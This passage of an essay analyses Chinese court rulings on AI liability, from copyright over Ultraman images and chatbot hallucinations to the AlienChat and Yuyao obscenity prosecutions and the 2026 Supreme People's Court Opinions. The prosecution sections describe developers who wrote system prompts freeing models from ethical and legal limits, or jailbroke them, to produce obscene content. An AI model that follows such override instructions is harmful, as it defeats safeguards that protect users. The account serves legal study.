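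The court ordered the company to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons and pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of the sum claimed. The claimant appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition, but the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. Meuwissen and colleagues report that the appeal court discussed technology neutrality when it rejected the unfair competition claim. The court found that the platform generated Ultraman only when users supplied Ultraman material, and that the company had not sought an improper competitive advantage.

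After the claimant sued, the company introduced blocking and review measures. The trial court concluded from these measures that the company could have acted earlier, while the appeal court saw them as a sign of a constructive attitude and a factor against finding unfair competition. Technology neutrality thus helped the company against the unfair competition claim but did not remove its liability for copyright infringement.

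### Objective liability or fault?

On 3 November 2025, Shanghai's Jinshan District People's Court cleared a platform with a similar training feature. It held a user liable for direct infringement because he or she had trained and published an add-on that generated Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's AI incident monitor entry *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

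The platform owed the claimant nothing. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, it had warned users, maintained complaint and review procedures, promptly removed the infringing models, improved its screening and forwarded the claimant's notices. MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) describes the Shanghai and Hangzhou courts as distinguishing neutral service providers from more active participants. "Neutral" is MLex's word, and the reported reasoning concerns the platform's conduct, not the nature of its technology.

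Ran and colleagues see two standards in the Ultraman rulings. The Guangzhou court applied an objective standard: generating an infringing picture was enough, regardless of what the provider knew or could control. The Hangzhou court required active involvement or fault before finding any infringement by the platform. Ma and colleagues, whose analysis includes the Shanghai judgment, instead describe a consensus that platforms do not infringe directly, need not screen users' inputs in advance, and are liable only if they fail to take reasonable care.

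The supposed consensus fits the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings much better than the Guangzhou ruling, which found direct infringement. Some of the difference comes from the facts. In Hangzhou and Shanghai, users supplied the pictures from which the add-ons learned the character, so the courts could treat those users as the direct infringers. In Guangzhou, the user typed a name and the likeness came from the model.

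The disagreement also affects orders to stop infringing more than it affects damages. Even the Guangzhou court examined fault before awarding damages, but it ordered the company to stop without first doing so, much as Cheng proposes. Under this approach, a company that only connects to someone else's model may have to install filters no matter how careful it has been. Under the Hangzhou approach, a claimant must prove lack of care even to establish contributory infringement.

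Ma and colleagues explain the lenient treatment of AI providers partly by technological neutrality, alongside industrial development and the public interest in creativity, but the published accounts do not show any of the three courts excusing copyright infringement on the ground of neutrality. They also read the Hangzhou judgment as recognizing model training as fair use. Ran and colleagues, quoting the judgment, report that the court mentioned fair use only when it refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material, since users might study or enjoy such pictures privately. No evidence showed that the company had trained its own base model on Ultraman, so the ruling offers little support for using neutrality to justify training.

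### The invented campus

False statements raise a different problem because the user did not ask for them. On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to what Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (浙江法治报, 2026) describes as a vocational college in Yunnan province. The answer included a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after Liang supplied admissions information from the college's website, and it suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

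Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The company argued that the chatbot's promise did not bind it, that it had taken reasonable care and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. It is not reported to have pleaded technology neutrality. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

The same newspaper's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives the court's reasoning. The chatbot could not make a binding promise itself because an AI system has no legal personality. Its words did not bind the company either, because the company had not used the model to convey such an offer or otherwise agreed to stand by its output. The judges added that a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

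The court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product. Services normally fall under the fault rule of Article 1165, while manufacturers are liable for defective products even without fault. The court reasoned that the chatbot has no single specific use against which inspectors could test its quality, that its information is not usually highly dangerous, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. It also found that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates.

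Lack of control is also central to the technology neutrality defense. Here, however, it led the court to require proof of fault, not to exempt the provider. The court divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

- For toxic, harmful or illegal content that the law prohibits, the provider has a strict duty of review.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with more specific warnings at the appropriate moment when a question involves personal safety or property.
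- It must use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more reliable.

The company met the second duty with notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. For the third, it showed that it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before the model answers. Song and Wang (2026) report in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* that the court would expect more from services in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. The court also considered it technically unrealistic to check the accuracy of every answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

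Commenting on the judgment, Cheng described the duty concerning prohibited content as a duty of result, meaning that the provider is at fault if the model generates such content. The duty concerning accuracy is a duty of conduct, as in Cheng's reading of the Interim Measures. Providers therefore have much less protection in cases of prohibited content than the general label "fault liability" suggests.

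The case did little to test the standard, because Liang would probably have lost under strict product liability too. That rule would also have required damage and causation, but Liang gave no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected Liang's choice of college.

### The invented criminal record

The court in Nanjing heard a case about a more serious falsehood. In late September 2024, the lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his own name and profession on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Its "AI smart answer" stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The answer cited "search results" as its source, but no such judgment existed.

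Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly, but the false claim did not completely disappear. He sued in the Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court, seeking deletion, a prominent apology and more than 450,000 yuan. Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable and that the wording of users' questions affects the answers. It also expressly pleaded technology neutrality, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), and argued that liability for the limits of current technology would be too harsh on new research.

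The court rejected the defense. According to a People's Court Daily account reposted in Sina's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), the court regarded the feature as "content output" rather than the "information integration" of a traditional search engine. Baidu had combined text with Li's photograph and displayed the result in a publicly accessible space. It therefore owed a higher duty to review content and control risks than a service that only finds other people's pages. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal in a ruling the legal press reported in June 2026.

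The reported reasoning does not depend on Baidu's failure to respond to complaints, although that failure makes the case look like one about notice. Once the court treated the answer as Baidu's own publication, Li did not need the notice rule to establish liability. The absence of effective filters also matters, though the most specific account of what Baidu should have done comes from Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, who argued that a provider can foresee the danger of false criminal records and should use filters, fact checks and rapid correction where technically feasible.

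The Nanjing ruling is compatible with the Hangzhou judgment, even though the provider lost in Nanjing. Liang claimed only financial harm, and the Hangzhou court said it could not infer unlawful conduct from such harm alone, as it might from the infringement of a personality right. In addition, a warning can prompt a user such as Liang to check an answer, but it does little for a person whose reputation suffers when strangers read one.

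Baidu had to apologize to Li in writing but paid no damages. The court found that Li had not proved his losses and also considered the early state of the technology and Baidu's eventual corrections. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as holding providers accountable without imposing strict liability. Because Li lacked proof of loss, it is hard to tell how much the concern for innovation reduced the remedy.

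The court chose a written apology to limit further harm from online circulation. This spares Li more publicity but does not correct what people who saw the answer may still believe. Xu Wei considers apologies unsuitable for this kind of infringement and proposes that the provider send a clarification to users who received the false content, or publish one on a dedicated page.

### Fake product recommendations

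In the Hangzhou unfair-competition case, a social media platform sued two companies over a writing tool. The platform's rules require users to share real experiences. The tool generated posts in the platform's style, including product recommendations and travel guides, through modules named after the platform's formats. A user entered a product's name and main features, clicked once, and within seconds received several hundred words that read like a personal review.

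The Hangzhou Internet Court found in February 2025 that the operators had engaged in unfair competition. On appeal, they argued that their technical service was neutral, that users' instructions determined the text and that users chose what to do with it. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the finding in August 2025, as Liu Yinheng and Zou Junqi (刘胤衡、邹竣麒, 2026) reported in the China Youth Daily article *当“种草笔记”由AI生成，还能信吗*.

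The appeal court first found that the tool was a generative AI service because it turned brief instructions into a complete text. It then found that the operators had built the tool for one platform, steered users towards describing experiences they had not had, and charged for tiered memberships. Zhang Zongbin, a judge's assistant at the appeal court at the time, explained that AI technology is neutral but its application is not. Zhang considered the tool essentially different from a general-purpose writing tool that follows users' instructions without targeting a platform.

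The courts treated the platform's body of authentic posts as a legally protected competitive interest and held that the operators had breached their duty of care. The operators had to stop and pay 100,000 yuan, including expenses, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*.

The same appeal court had rejected the unfair-competition claim over Ultraman eight months earlier. The platform in that case offered a general training feature that users directed towards the character, whereas the operators in this case chose the target themselves, and their product required no evidence that the user had tried what the post recommended. The service was not neutral, because its design and advertising encouraged invented reviews, even though someone with real experience of a product could have used it honestly.

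## A criminal prosecution and the Supreme People's Court's rules, 2025 to 2026

The civil rulings required AI companies to pay modest damages or apologize, but criminal courts have sent developers to prison. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two people behind AlienChat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. Chinese media call it the country's first conviction of this kind. A year later, the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on AI disputes. The guidance deals mainly with civil liability but also sets out the Court's policy on AI crime.

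### The AlienChat prosecution

AlienChat's makers offered it to young people for intimate company and emotional support. Most reports call the two defendants by the pseudonyms Wang and Li. They began building the app in May 2023 and released it in June, about two months before the Interim Measures took effect. They had not trained a model themselves. Zhang Yushuo (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the app relied on foreign language models, which the defendants connected without a security assessment or registration.

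The case centred on the app's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. The trial court found that the defendants had written and revised these instructions to get around the models' ethical limits so that the app could keep producing obscene replies. According to Zhang Yushuo, the prompts allowed explicit sexual content and included an instruction that morality, ethics and law need not constrain the model. The defendants also ranked popular characters and rewarded their creators. They reviewed the characters' backgrounds but did not substantively check users' messages or the model's replies.

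Police arrested the pair in April 2024 after users reported the app. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan in fees, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of their 12,495 chat segments, about 29 percent, as obscene. Those segments came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample excluded non-paying users, who made up most of the app's registered users.

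Under Gao's test, which weighs lawful uses against unlawful ones, these figures are not overwhelming. AlienChat's defense is much weaker on encouragement, because its developers wrote permission for sexual content into the model's instructions.

The authorities classified the offence differently at each stage. Police opened the case as illegal use of information networks and then detained Wang for producing obscene materials for profit, according to Beijing News's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026). Prosecutors charged Wang with disseminating such materials, but the trial court convicted both defendants of producing them. On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing and disseminating but left the sentences at four years for Wang and eighteen months for Li. Article 363, the provision used against Kuaibo, lists these acts as alternatives, so the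 change did not by itself require a heavier penalty.

Whether the charge is production or dissemination affects the neutrality argument. The judges in Kuaibo could call the company's conduct dissemination because it delivered stored films to many viewers. The AlienChat trial court accepted that private chats lacked such an audience, though it considered the social harm serious. It avoided this problem by convicting the developers of production, but then had to explain why text that a foreign model generated at a user's request was the developers' product.

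The court gave two reasons. It cited the Interim Measures, under which AI providers bear a producer's responsibility, and it held that the defendants had played a decisive role by steering the model towards obscene output. The second reason is much stronger, because being a content producer under the regulations does not establish that someone "produced" an obscene text under the Criminal Law. If it did, the provider of any public chatbot would be criminally responsible for producing whatever obscene text users managed to extract from it.

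The first reports of the appeal judgment relied on a defendant's family and defence counsel. They give the outcome but not the reasoning, so it is unclear why the appeal court restored the finding of dissemination. The court may regard an obscene reply to a single user as dissemination, or it may have relied on the number of users or the promotion of popular characters.

### What the defence argued

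The press accounts do not mention a plea of technology neutrality by name, but the defence used several elements of that argument. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that users had steered the conversations and that nobody else saw them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). He also said that Wang had edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies anyway.

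This is hard to reconcile with the prompt, since Zhou himself quoted a line telling the model that "explicit sexual content" was to be expected. The weakness of the foreign models means the prompt contributed less to the obscene replies, but a developer who knows that a model readily produces such content has more reason to check its output.

Zhou also argued that the authorities should have tried a warning or a request for correction before turning to criminal law. Unlike the network security offence in Article 286-1, the obscenity offence does not require a prior order to correct, so people at a start-up can face prison under it even if they have never defied a regulator.

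The appeal court adjourned its first hearing, on 14 January 2026, because of the technical dispute. The defence had asked for expert testimony and for an experiment to show whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. At the second hearing, on 21 May, an expert chosen by the court testified, mainly on whether the large model had obvious defects, Zhou told Southern Metropolis Daily in *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). The proposed experiment would have held the prosecution to too high a standard, because a prompt can contribute to an obscene reply without making it inevitable. It would be more useful to compare how often the same model gave such replies with and without the prompt.

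### Producer or assistant?

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, regards the developers as suppliers of a tool who at most helped users generate pornography. The South China Morning Post reports that he doubts such helpers should be punished when the authorities did not charge the users. This neutral assistance argument is stronger than the one available to Kuaibo, whose uploaders were themselves spreading obscene films. A person who privately gets a chatbot to write an erotic story has normally committed no crime for the developers to assist.

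But the same fact can support the opposite conclusion, because if the developers produced the text themselves, their guilt does not depend on anyone else's. A mainland analyst who spoke to the newspaper anonymously took roughly this view, arguing that a model designed to give users explicit content endangers society even if each chat is private. Lawyers consulted for *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) said little about authorship and urged clearer safety protocols for providers.

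A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, directly addressed authorship in a similar case. The defendants were a former programmer at a large game company, surnamed Zheng, and five others. They jailbroke a model, defeating its built-in safety limits, and in January 2025 launched a paid service on an overseas platform. Users chose a character, received pornographic text and could spend points on pictures. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but earned only about 170,000 yuan, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Examiners classed more than 9,000 of 12,500 sampled still images as obscene.

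The defendants pointed out that users had selected the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It convicted all six of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed. The judge in charge, Zhu Zhanglin, told Legal Daily that "technology neutrality" does not protect developers from liability and that they are still producers even though an AI system outputs the content.

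The test of substantial control needs a limit, since every provider builds the framework in which its users type. The Yuyao defendants differ from other providers because they removed the safeguards on purpose. A company that keeps its filters in place has done nothing comparable if a determined user gets around them. AlienChat is closer to the Yuyao case, though it began as a companion service and most of the sampled chat was not obscene.

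Zhu also suggested that courts distinguish bulk generation from generation on request, distinguish public circulation from closed exchanges, and discount totals inflated by the ease of generating content. Zhu's approach gives some weight to AlienChat's argument about private chats, but only in sentencing.

### Criminal policy in the 2026 Opinions

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published its guidance, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (法发〔2026〕10号), which lawyers call the Opinions. It has 24 articles and applies existing statutes, because China has no general AI law. Sarah Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* classifies it as judicial policy rather than a formal judicial interpretation. The guidance creates no new law but carries considerable practical authority with the lower courts.

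Under Article 2, judges must severely punish those who intentionally use AI to commit crimes. For "innovative conduct" in developing and applying AI, they must be cautious and strictly follow two principles: only a statute can make conduct criminal, and the punishment must fit the crime. People's Court Daily, the Court's newspaper, reported in *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) that the Court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, then wanted a firmer message, and the drafters added Article 20. The Court describes Article 20 as a statement of principle. Its examples include fraud, defamation and a driver who fits a device to evade the monitoring of a driver-assistance system.

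All these examples concern people who use AI as a tool, so they do not settle Yan's question of when a provider is liable for what users get its model to produce. Article 2 also does not indicate how to distinguish innovation from crime when a developer loosens a model's restrictions to make it a better companion. The Opinions can have had little or no influence on the Yuyao verdict, since OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026) listed it the day after the Court published them. The AlienChat appeal judgment came three months later, but the press reports on it do not mention the Opinions.

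### Fault as the default

In civil cases, Article 3 makes fault liability the rule unless a statute provides for strict liability or a presumption of fault. This differs from the strict liability that Xu Wei had earlier preferred and from the expert drafts, which would have presumed fault. Existing exceptions, such as strict liability for defective products, remain. According to Sarah Zhao, the Court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability while the industry is young.

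The article also lists what a court should weigh when it decides whether someone was at fault:

- the setting in which the AI operates, its degree of autonomy and transparency, and its potential risks and reach;
- the precautions that developers and providers took, and what was technically possible;
- how far a user could foresee and control the harm from an infringement committed with AI.

A provider can use these factors to make much of the case for neutrality by showing that its product has general uses, that it took the usual precautions and that nobody could have prevented the particular answer. Article 2 supports this argument by directing courts to distinguish general from specialised models, and open from closed ones, according to the risks they create and each party's control. But the same factors count against a company that designed a narrow product for a risky purpose or left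 out an available filter.

### Copyright, evidence and open-source code

Article 12 applies the same idea to copyright. Li Jian, who heads the Court's intellectual property division, explained that nobody escapes liability merely because AI generated the infringing content, and that responsibility must match a party's control and duty of care. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026), Li said that courts consider the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and what they earned.

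These factors are closer to the Hangzhou court's reasoning on Ultraman than to the Guangzhou court's. Li linked them to fault and the division of liability, which leaves open whether a court may order a careful provider to stop.

Li also described how the parties share the burden of proof. A copyright owner must produce initial evidence that the AI system generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the sources of its training data, the training process and how the model operates, with scientific support if necessary. Li reasoned that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence.

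This makes neutrality harder to plead, though it does not presume fault, because a developer can no longer rely on the claim that its model is too complex to explain. Cheng Zijiao (程子姣, 2026), in the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, points to a related rule in the Opinions. If a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavourable to the party withholding it. The rule will help least against a company that only connects to someone else's model, since such a company may never have had the training records.

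The Opinions treat developers who give code away most generously. If a developer supplies code modules free under an open-source licence and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find that it bears no liability for infringement, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). This is the closest the Opinions come to the original technology neutrality defense, in which someone supplies a tool with lawful uses and others decide what to do with it. However, the exemption is at the court's discretion and requires the developer to disclose the risks. It would not obviously help a company that builds a paid chatbot on the free code, since that company is itself a provider.

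Opinion was so divided during drafting that the Court left two copyright questions open: whether AI-generated content can be protected by copyright, and how to treat the training of models on works without permission. The Court has therefore neither approved nor rejected Xu Xiaoben's use of neutrality to justify training. Until the drafters are ready to write a rule, they plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and an internal question-and-answer service.

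### Notice and the red flag

Article 7 covers generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. If the model generates such content without malicious prompting, the provider must promptly take necessary measures after notice, such as stopping the generation of that content, or be liable for the harm caused. The notice must contain preliminary evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. If a user maliciously induces the content, the user is liable. The provider may also be liable if it ignores a notice, and its measures against malicious prompting may include blocking the prompts.

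The drafters justified this use of the safe harbour by arguing that infringement through generative AI closely resembles older forms of online infringement. The analogy works well when a user gets a model to produce a defamatory story and then posts it. It is weaker for a hallucination, which the Nanjing court had already treated as the provider's own output.

Zhou Jiahai, head of the Court's research office, explained the notice rule in remarks reported by Cheng Zijiao. Zhou said that output depends on training data, the model's parameters and users' prompts. Providers cannot foresee everything users will type, and there is too much output for the law to require them to predict, review and block each item. Once they receive notice, however, they can act and should do so.

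Two days after the Court released the Opinions, its newspaper, the People's Court Daily, shifted the emphasis to companies' responsibility. The paper wrote in a headline that technology is no "exemption card" and quoted the adjudication committee's view that companies cannot take profits without responsibility. If providers ignore an obvious likelihood of infringement, the committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, the red-flag rule. The Opinions have no article on this, but the drafters addressed it in a separate commentary on how to apply them.

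The two positions are partly compatible, because a company may be unable to check millions of answers and still know that a particular one is false. It is harder to say how general that knowledge may be. Every provider knows that its model sometimes invents facts about people, and if that counted as a red flag, the notice requirement would have little effect. General knowledge was enough to convict Kuaibo, but regulators had already penalized that company.

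Article 1197 is also an awkward basis for liability over hallucinations, because it makes a provider jointly liable only when a user has infringed, and a user who asks an innocent question has not. In such cases, a court would do better to rely on ordinary fault under Article 3 and ask whether the provider should have prevented this kind of falsehood.

### An invented conviction

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose chatbot about an accountant called Lin, and it replies that Lin went to prison for embezzlement. Lin has no criminal record, and the user did nothing to provoke the answer.

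Before Lin complains, Article 7 gives no basis for a claim against the provider. Lin could still argue fault under Article 3, for instance that the provider had no safeguard against false criminal accusations. The provider would cite Zhou Jiahai's point about volume and show warnings and technical measures like those that satisfied the Hangzhou court in the case of the invented campus. Lin's position is stronger if the answer appeared in a public search feature, as in Nanjing, or if the provider's own records show that staff had seen the accusation and done nothing. If only one user received the answer and others were unlikely to, Cheng Xiao would also ask whether it had reached enough people to injure Lin's reputation.

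Lin then sends the provider a screenshot, the wording of the question, proof of identity and a certificate showing no criminal record. After that, the provider cannot claim it was unaware of this false statement. Article 7 requires "necessary measures" without prescribing a method, so the provider does not have to retrain the whole model at once. A filter that blocks answers linking Lin to embezzlement might be enough, provided it also works when the question is worded differently. If the provider acts promptly, Article 7 should protect it, though Lin could still have a claim based on earlier fault.

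A provider that does nothing is liable, but the extent of its liability is less certain. Article 1195 of the Civil Code limits a passive provider's liability to the further harm after notice. The part of Article 7 on spontaneous output refers to the harm caused, without that limit. A court could read this as only the harm caused by the delay, which would fit a notice-based rule, or as all the harm from the false statement.

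Three weeks later, another user asks whether Lin has ever been in trouble, and the chatbot repeats the accusation. Article 7 does not specify whether Lin must send a new notice. The provider can argue that it took reasonable measures and that a model may produce the same falsehood in ways nobody predicted. Lin can answer that the provider already knew the accusation was false and had a duty to stop generating this specific accusation about Lin. Lin has the stronger argument if the provider blocked only the original question. If the provider used a broad filter, tested it with varied wording and acted again as soon as the accusation reappeared, a finding of fault would be much harder to justify. Xu Wei's proposal to require providers to prevent repetition for a certain period, within technical limits, would lead to a similar result.

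Under Article 8, Lin can ask the court for an injunction to stop the infringement before a final judgment if Lin has evidence that delay would cause irreparable harm. To get damages, Lin would have to prove loss separately, which Li Xiaoliang could not do against Baidu.
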